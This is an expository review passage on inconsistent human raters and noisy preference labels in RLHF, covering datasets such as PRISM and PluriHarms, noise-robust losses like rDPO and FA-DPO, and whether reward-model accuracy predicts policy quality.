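Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the answers developers collect are not preferences in the first place. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. They distinguish four kinds of response:

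| Kind | What happens | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but answers anyway | Exclude it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the response | Fix the task or screen raters |
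| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, perhaps not fully settled | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

Four tests have been proposed for finding out why a rater's judgements are inconsistent. Repeating an item later should expose non-attitudes, and rewording it should expose constructed preferences. Reversing the order of the two responses can catch raters who aren't paying attention, and asking about related items shows whether a rater has a coherent position. None of these tests detects raters who consistently interpret "helpful" differently from one another. For example, one may take it to mean informative and another comforting. These raters have stable preferences but are answering different questions, so the question needs to be clearer.

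The team looked for inconsistency in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbots' answers, they found 683 cases of one person rating two near-duplicates, and in 136 of them (19.9 per cent) the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the scores were that far apart in 240 of 673 such cases (35.7 per cent).

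Both percentages mix self-contradiction with differences that may be sensible. In 71 of the 136 PRISM cases, the two responses differed, and a person can reasonably prefer one answer to a question over another. The other 65 had identical prompts and responses. The paper doesn't report how many identical pairs received similar scores, so the true rate of self-contradiction is unknown. A robustness check on a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs found a rate of 54.9 per cent, but that figure probably has the same problem.

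The 673 PluriHarms cases cover only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought that four of those pairs deserved different scores. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2 per cent of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. The average score for that pair also shifted, from 79.6 to 64.7. On a pair about reverse-engineering an app, 22 per cent of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the two averages were 48.2 and 49.3. Wording can therefore bias a whole group's scores or only add noise to individual scores, depending on the prompt.

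For the strictest test, the team hand-sorted the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could see as balanced or as evasive. The examples are persuasive, but the sorting depended heavily on what the exchange was about, so it was almost inevitable that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges would be classed as non-attitudes.

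### Do inconsistent raters lean one way?

The paper claims that inconsistency biases harm ratings downward. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. If this gap reflects unstable judgement, treating all raters equally makes a model too permissive.

The consistency measure behind this result doesn't use repeated items, however. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, it is

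$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected from the same number of their scores at random}}$$

A rater who gives three weapons prompts 95, 95 and 100 looks more consistent than one who gives them 40, 70 and 95 because they differ in seriousness, even if the second rater would repeat every score exactly. Strict raters also score close to the top of the scale, which leaves less room for variance in the most harmful themes. The 13-point gap might therefore mean only that strict raters bunch their scores together.

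Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its harm was above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6 per cent of prompts. But their appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent raters vote and 11 when only the less consistent ones do, with no explanation of how these counts relate to the percentage. The counts add up to 28, which would be about 18.6 per cent of 150 prompts. If the percentage was calculated that way, filtering out inconsistent raters flipped only 17 prompts, or about 11 per cent.

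Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance. After accounting for those traits, differences between raters made up about 11 per cent of the remaining variance. Differences between themes made up about half, perhaps because some themes contain more varied prompts. A single competence score per rater would therefore miss most of this variation.

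Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer noise models, such as those that give each rater and each item its own noise level, already solve the problem. They accept that such models could accommodate the inconsistencies, and that someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. But they reply that the four kinds of response need different treatment, and that placing them all on one scale of noise hides which treatment is needed. An answer that depends on the wording contains some information about values if the wording stays fixed, but an answer from someone with no opinion contains none. They add that standard noise models cope badly with errors that lean in one direction.

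The first argument is strong. Saravanan and colleagues' proof supports it, because extra parameters can't recover a distinction that single votes don't record. The second argument is much weaker because it depends on the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues explicitly leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

Measuring how often raters agree with themselves need not cost much. One proposal is to repeat 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In the proposal's example, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The recommended minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person is enough to spot random clicking but not to make fine distinctions. With 20 repeats, the estimate for a rater whose true rate of self-agreement is 80 per cent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

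### Judgement that shifts during the work

A rater's consistency can also change over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured this in sentiment labels for Setswana political texts. Raters most often disagreed about whether a text was negative or neutral, and this confusion was stable across batches, as expected if the texts were ambiguous. Agreement fell in later batches because confusion rose between all the labels. The paper attributes this partly to "autopilot labelling" and partly to raters working at different times.

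Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that difficult working conditions could bias raters as well as make them careless. They hypothesise that raters under sustained distress come to favour responses that immediately validate a user's feelings. Suppose a fifth of judgements come from people in this state, and it raises their chance of preferring the validating response by 15 points. The overall preference for that response then rises from 50 to 53 per cent, and the Bradley–Terry gap from 0 to 0.12. With a drift penalty of 0.1, even this small gap would lead the optimal policy to multiply the odds of the validating response over the other by 3.3.

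More raters would not remove the shift. If raters who share an employer and a schedule also tend to err together, a large workforce gives less information than the same number of independent raters. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give about as much information as 48 independent raters.

So far this is only a proposal, and the paper contains no data from raters and uses illustrative numbers. The evidence that annotation work causes distress comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people comparing chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, the most direct being that raters prefer validation more as they are exposed to more disturbing material, but testing it requires records that only companies hold. They also plan a pilot on three versions of an open model,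 using 200 prompts, to check whether they can measure the predicted style reliably, though it couldn't show that raters' distress caused that style.

Competence estimates would miss such a change, as they miss any bias that all raters share. It would be better to show raters the same pairs early and late in a work shift. If the change had occurred, their later answers would differ from their earlier ones, mostly in the same direction.

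### Disagreement as a margin

A developer can also let disagreement determine how far apart two scores should be, without deciding which raters are competent. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, do this with the margin loss from Llama 2. If $k$ out of $n$ votes go to the first response, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

Ten votes to none gives a margin of 1, seven to three gives 0.4, and an even split gives 0. Human votes would have cost too much, so the team had Llama-3 70B judge each pair ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. The resulting margin measures one model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with how much people's tastes differ.

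The team trained a small reward model this way and tested it on 150 pairs, 25 from each of six datasets. Three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each response. The correlation between these estimates and the model's predictions rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several acceptable answers, but hardly changed on prompts with one correct answer. The biggest gain was on PRISM, from 0.472 to 0.658, but with 25 examples the 95 per cent interval around 0.472 is roughly 0.09 to 0.73, which includes the higher figure. The correlation fell on two of the six datasets. The team also tuned the learning rate of its own model but used a downloaded model as the baseline, so the margin may not explain the whole gain.

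Margins helped here, which is a little surprising because they widen score gaps beyond what the votes imply. If 70 per cent of people prefer one kind of poem, a margin of 0.4 raises the prediction to 74 per cent. Soft labels would set the target at 70 per cent, but the paper doesn't test them.

### Keeping groups' scores separate

Ivey and colleagues' method, NUTMEG, estimates a separate true label for each group of raters, whereas the margin method still gives each response one score. NUTMEG assumes that each rater gives their group's true label with some probability, called their competence, and otherwise follows a personal habit, such as always saying yes. The three lovers of plain poems would then all have high competence because they agree with one another, but someone in their group who clicked at random would not.

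In the simulation, NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard method that assumes one true label. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its labels for the minority were still less accurate than those for the majority, mainly for lack of data. With five labels per item and a fifth of raters in the minority, about a third of items have no label from a minority rater, and NUTMEG has to estimate one from other items. The simulated groups also matched NUTMEG's assumption that everyone in a group shares the same opinion.

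To use NUTMEG, a developer needs to know who belongs to which group. They could use demographic information or infer the groups from behaviour, but ordinary preference data may not contain enough detail to infer them. Saravanan and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis that pairwise choices alone generally can't identify hidden groups with different preferences, while richer answers, such as rankings of three responses, can.

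The same approach would give a reward model one set of scores per group. Suppose the seven score a sentimental poem 0.5 above a restrained one, while the three score it 3 below. A method that ignores the three would choose the sentimental poem, but weighting the two groups by size puts the restrained poem 0.55 ahead. A developer could also serve each user according to their own group's scores.

Adding scores across groups assumes that a point means the same thing in each group. Under Bradley–Terry, a group whose members answer less consistently will have smaller gaps between its scores, and therefore less influence, even if its members care just as much. The number of groups is also a judgement call. If every rater is a group of one, only the rater's own votes can contradict that group's scores, and without repeated questions every rater looks perfectly competent.

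## What rater error costs a trained model

Correcting rater errors can at most undo the harm those errors do to the trained model. That harm depends on how many errors there are, and even more on whether they are random or follow a pattern.

### Random errors

Suppose a share $p$ of raters would prefer A to B if nobody made mistakes, but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all answers come out reversed, whatever the pair. The share of recorded votes for A is then

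$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

If a correct vote would favour A with probability $p$, and each vote is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, then the probability of a recorded vote for A is $q = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. The first term covers votes for A that were left unchanged, and the second covers votes for B that were flipped to A. If $p$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, $q$ is 0.74. Crowd-BT gives the same formula when every rater has an $\eta$ of 0.8. *ROPO* (2024) proves that DPO trained on such data fits $q$ instead of $p$.

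As long as $\varepsilon$ is below a half, a response that most raters prefer still gets most of the votes, so the order survives. The gaps between scores shrink, and the largest gaps shrink most. These are the effects of reversing 20 per cent of answers:

| True preference for A | Recorded preference | True gap | Recorded gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.0% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 2.9 times as many |
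| 90% | 74.0% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 5.9 times as many |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 46 times as many |

The last column shows how much more data a developer who knows $\varepsilon$ would need to estimate the true gap as precisely as error-free answers would allow. The developer recovers $p$ by subtracting $\varepsilon$ from $q$ and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$, and the division magnifies the chance variation in $q$. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) give the increase in comparisons as a factor of roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, or 2.8 here. That is about right for close pairs but much too low for lopsided ones, where error-free answers would hardly vary.

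For best-of-N sampling, which needs only the order of the responses, perfectly correcting random errors therefore helps about as much as adding data. If InstructGPT's raters were wrong one time in six, the correction would be equivalent to having 2.25 times as many comparisons of close pairs. Correction can help reinforcement learning more, because it uses the gaps between scores. With 20 per cent of judgements reversed, no recorded gap can exceed 1.39 on average, so a response that almost everyone rejects as harmful scores only moderately below a dull one.

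### Errors that follow a pattern

More data doesn't help if the errors favour one kind of response. Suppose 60 per cent of careful raters prefer A to B, which is longer. If a fifth of answers come from people who pick the longer response without reading, A gets 0.8 × 60, or 48 per cent of the votes, and B wins however many people vote. If those people had clicked at random instead, A would have won with 58 per cent.

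A reward model can learn raters' bias towards length and style because both are detectable in the text. Position bias acts like random error once the developer randomises the order of the responses, because the model's input doesn't include which side of the screen each response was on.

### Experiments with reversed labels

Researchers can measure these costs by reversing some of the labels in a dataset before training. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random reversals with reversals that depend on length. The model is Pythia-2.8B, trained with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and the figures show how often its implied scores rank a pair correctly:

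| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Depending on length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10 per cent of labels at random lowered accuracy by 1 point, while reversing 10 per cent by length lowered it by almost 12. The individual figures are rough, because accuracy sometimes rises as errors increase, but the difference between the two rows is large. Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy data, performed well despite random reversals, but did worse than guessing when 20 per cent or more of labels were reversed by length.

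Other work also found that moderate random error does little harm to accuracy. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of their strength labels with random ones, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3 to 80.4 per cent. Fewer than a quarter of the preferences were reversed, because many of the random labels still favoured the same response as the original label. Accuracy fell least on safety questions and more on hard chat and reasoning questions.

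*PaTaRM* (2025) reports that reversing 10 to 20 per cent of labels raised its reward model's peak score, perhaps because the model then relied less on superficial patterns. At 50 per cent, the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fell to chance, while PaTaRM's stayed above it. Labels reversed half the time contain no information about preferences, so any remaining accuracy must come from the language model's earlier training.

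Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the gaps between scores as well as accuracy. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, several times each on Anthropic's comparisons. Reversing 10 per cent of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing about 16 per cent of labels halved the average gap for the smaller model, and reversing 33 per cent halved it for the larger one. Wu concludes that standard accuracy tests miss serious damage, but this pattern is mostly what random errors should produce. By the formula above, the gap halves at 25 per cent for close pairs and at 19 per cent for pairs with 90 per cent agreement. The larger model's 33 per cent is higher than the formula allows for any pair, so something else must have affected its scores too.

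Wu also had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the error rate rose and vanished at 50 per cent. Every reward model still gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Adding candidates can't lower the highest score, so a developer who watched only those scores would see progress that wasn't there. The correlation between score and response length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.39.

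Errors on close pairs did the most damage. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller model changed its preference on 40 per cent of pairs, compared with 23 per cent when the reversed pairs had the largest gaps. This is worrying because raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs. However, the test is harsher than real rating because Wu reversed every one of the close pairs, while an unsure rater would get about half of them right.

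Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, measured the effect on the policy. They reversed whole categories of pairs, picked out by features such as the length of the responses, and then trained Pythia-1B with DPO. Win rates are against the model before preference training, as judged by DeepSeek-V3:

| Labels reversed | UltraFeedback, accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate | HH_Golden, accuracy | HH_Golden, win rate |
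|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.22% | 67.00% | 98.89% | 87.00% |
| 10% | 61.77% | 60.10% | 93.50% | 34.05% |
| 20% | 58.63% | 56.35% | 83.53% | 29.95% |
| 30% | 55.43% | 64.70% | 73.30% | 21.05% |
| 40% | 51.87% | 64.35% | 58.63% | 26.85% |

Accuracy was a poor guide to the policy's win rate on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell almost to chance, but the win rate fell by less than 3 points. The first UltraFeedback run also used about 19,000 more pairs, so it isn't strictly comparable. On HH_Golden, reversing 10 per cent of labels cut the win rate from 87 to 34 per cent, even though accuracy stayed above 93 per cent. The preferred and rejected responses in HH_Golden differ in origin as well as quality, and a small share of reversed pairs may be enough to teach a policy to imitate the wrong source.

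### Losses that allow for errors

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues change the DPO loss so that random errors cancel out on average. If $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ is the ordinary loss for a pair and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ is the loss with the label reversed, robust DPO, or rDPO, uses

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the better response scores 1 point higher and the share of reversed labels, $\varepsilon$, is 0.2. The ordinary loss with the correct label is 0.313. The robust loss is −0.020 if the recorded label is correct and 1.647 if it is reversed. Since 80 per cent of labels are correct, the robust loss averages 0.313, the same as the ordinary loss on error-free data.

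The developer must know $\varepsilon$ in advance. In the earlier example, where A got 74 per cent of the votes, the correct rate of 0.2 recovers the true gap of 2.20. Assuming 0.1 gives a gap of 1.39, and assuming 0.25 gives 3.89. At 0.3 no finite gap fits, because that many errors should have given B at least 30 per cent of the votes, and B got only 26. Even at the correct rate, a network that memorises individual pairs can widen their gaps forever if each pair has only one judgement, because the gradient never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

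An older alternative, conservative DPO, trains on soft labels of $1-\varepsilon$. This limits overconfidence, but it shrinks the gap in the example further, to 0.59.

In the main test of rDPO, a small language model learned to write positive film reviews from data with 40 per cent of labels reversed. The average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with rDPO, matching the result of ordinary DPO on clean data. When the team trained a separate reward model and used reinforcement learning, the same correction raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

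The researchers who developed rDPO knew the error rate when they had reversed the labels themselves. For Anthropic's comparisons they didn't know it, so they tried several values and found that 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO then improved the win rate by 51.2 per cent over the starting model, against 45.8 per cent for ordinary DPO. This is encouraging evidence that rDPO helps with natural errors, although a model judged the responses. Xu and colleagues ran experiments in which the chance of an error depended on features of the pair. On UltraFeedback, rDPO had a lower win rate than ordinary DPO at every error level. On HH_Golden, it did much better than ordinary DPO once they had added errors.

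Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that they say tolerates a wrong guess about the error rate:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Apart from a constant, this is the Crowd-BT likelihood with the same η for every rater. Labels that strongly contradict the network's scores therefore have little influence on training, whereas under rDPO they have even more influence than under the ordinary loss.

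Wang and colleagues prove that the loss still has the right solution if the developer overestimates $\varepsilon$. Their analysis assumes that, without errors, everyone would prefer the same response. If 10 per cent of people sincerely prefer the other one, an overestimate inflates the gap just as it does in rDPO. The overestimate doesn't change the order of the two responses, but a developer who needs accurate gaps still has to know the error rate.

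Xu and colleagues' correction, FA-DPO, uses the same likelihood but estimates a separate error rate for each pair from features such as length. With 40 per cent of UltraFeedback labels reversed, its accuracy was 70.77 per cent, against 51.87 for ordinary DPO, and its win rate was 69.80 per cent, against 64.35. The test suited the method well, because the researchers reversed the label of every pair whose features passed a threshold, so the errors followed a rule that FA-DPO could learn. Its accuracy was higher with 40 per cent of labels reversed than with 10 per cent.

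A developer can also leave out suspicious labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares each label with the network's predictions for similar texts and ignores a chosen share of the labels, starting with those that fit worst. The best share is roughly the error rate, so this method also needs an estimate of that rate. On a safety dataset with added errors, the method cut the reward model's mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057.

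The policies improved less. Pan and colleagues trained two language models with the corrected reward model and tested them on three sets of safety prompts. Scores rose by 1.2 to 5.1 points out of 100, and four of the six gains were below 3 points. The researchers did not train a policy with error-free labels for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much of the harm from rater error the correction undid.

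### From reward-model accuracy to the policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. They made ten versions of a reward model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each version in turn supplied the "true" scores, while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes. If training on the true scores raised a policy's average true score by 2 points and training on a substitute raised it by 1.5, training on the substitute achieved 75 per cent of the possible gain.

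The rank correlation between a substitute's accuracy and this percentage was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy therefore helped predict the percentage, but substitutes with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. The PPO runs had no drift penalty, which gave the policy more freedom to exploit mistakes in the scores. All ten reward models also came from one dataset with random errors, so reward models from different developers probably differ in more ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

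Testing on more responses to each prompt helps somewhat. When Wen and colleagues used five responses instead of two, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which the reward model must score one response above several worse ones, which is much harder than judging pairs. Llama 3.1 8B, used as a judge model, got 67.5 per cent of helpfulness pairs right but only 36.5 per cent of these sets. Results on the sets predicted performance on outside benchmarks better than pairwise accuracy did. The outside tests used best-of-N sampling, so this doesn't show that the benchmark would predict reinforcement learning results equally well.

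The best evidence from human judgements comes from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues. They used each of nine public reward models to choose among the same 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each set of choices. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and three untrained models.

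Accuracy on human preferences predicted the policies' ratings better than the other measures. The correlation was highest, at up to 0.80, when the accuracy score gave most weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. But with only nine reward models, the 95 per cent interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96. Measures of how well a reward model ranks whole chatbots had almost no correlation with the policies' ratings.

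The choice of reward model made a modest difference. The best policy was rated 1216 and the worst 1172, so users would prefer the best to the worst about 56 per cent of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of uncertainty. Two reward models with almost the same accuracy on hard prompts, 62.4 and 62.1 per cent, produced policies rated 1176 and 1204.

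Later work with reinforcement learning found an even weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores helped to identify poor reward models, but that all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies with PPO. Policies were worse when the reward model was built from a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily lead to stronger language models.

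Accuracy and policy quality can move in opposite directions. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets DPO margins by asking which of two pairs shows the stronger preference. When the researchers reversed some of those answers at random, the accuracy of one version rose slightly while its win rate fell. A correction that improves reward-model accuracy by a point or two may therefore not improve the policy, so developers need to test the policy itself.

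### Controls for a fair test

A convincing test of a correction would include the following:

- Equal amounts of data after filtering. The baseline should train on as many pairs as the corrected version, and for as many steps. The test of reliability-weighted DPO lacked this control.
- Random deletion as a baseline. This shows whether it matters which judgements the method removes. The comparison should cover agreement with humans as well as consistency.
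- Several training runs. In *Learning Where It Matters*, three runs of one method with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 1.4 points in win rate. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a 2-point gain from one run of each method could easily be luck.
- Held-out human judgements, with several raters per pair. If single votes are wrong one time in six, a perfect reward model scores only 83 per cent, and a true gain of 3 points looks like 2. The test also needs some answers that a program or an expert can check, because people share biases. On hard prompts in Preference Proxy Evaluations, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just picks the longer response, agreed with 59.8 per cent of human votes. That beat five of the reward models, but it chose correct answers over wrong ones only 46 per cent of the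 time.
- Natural errors as well as injected ones. With no added errors, FA-DPO's win rate was 66.85 per cent on UltraFeedback, against 67.00 for ordinary DPO, so its large gains elsewhere came from fixing errors that the researchers had put there. The natural error rate is also very uncertain. Pan and colleagues used software that flags implausible labels, and it flagged 3.6 per cent of one human-labelled dataset and 47.8 per cent of another. Flagged labels may be mistakes, close calls or minority opinions. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that its reward model disagreed with, 25 per cent of them in one dataset and 20 per cent in another, and DPO produced higher win rates on both. Without repeated judgements from the original raters, it is unclear whether this corrected mistakes or overrode sincere preferences.
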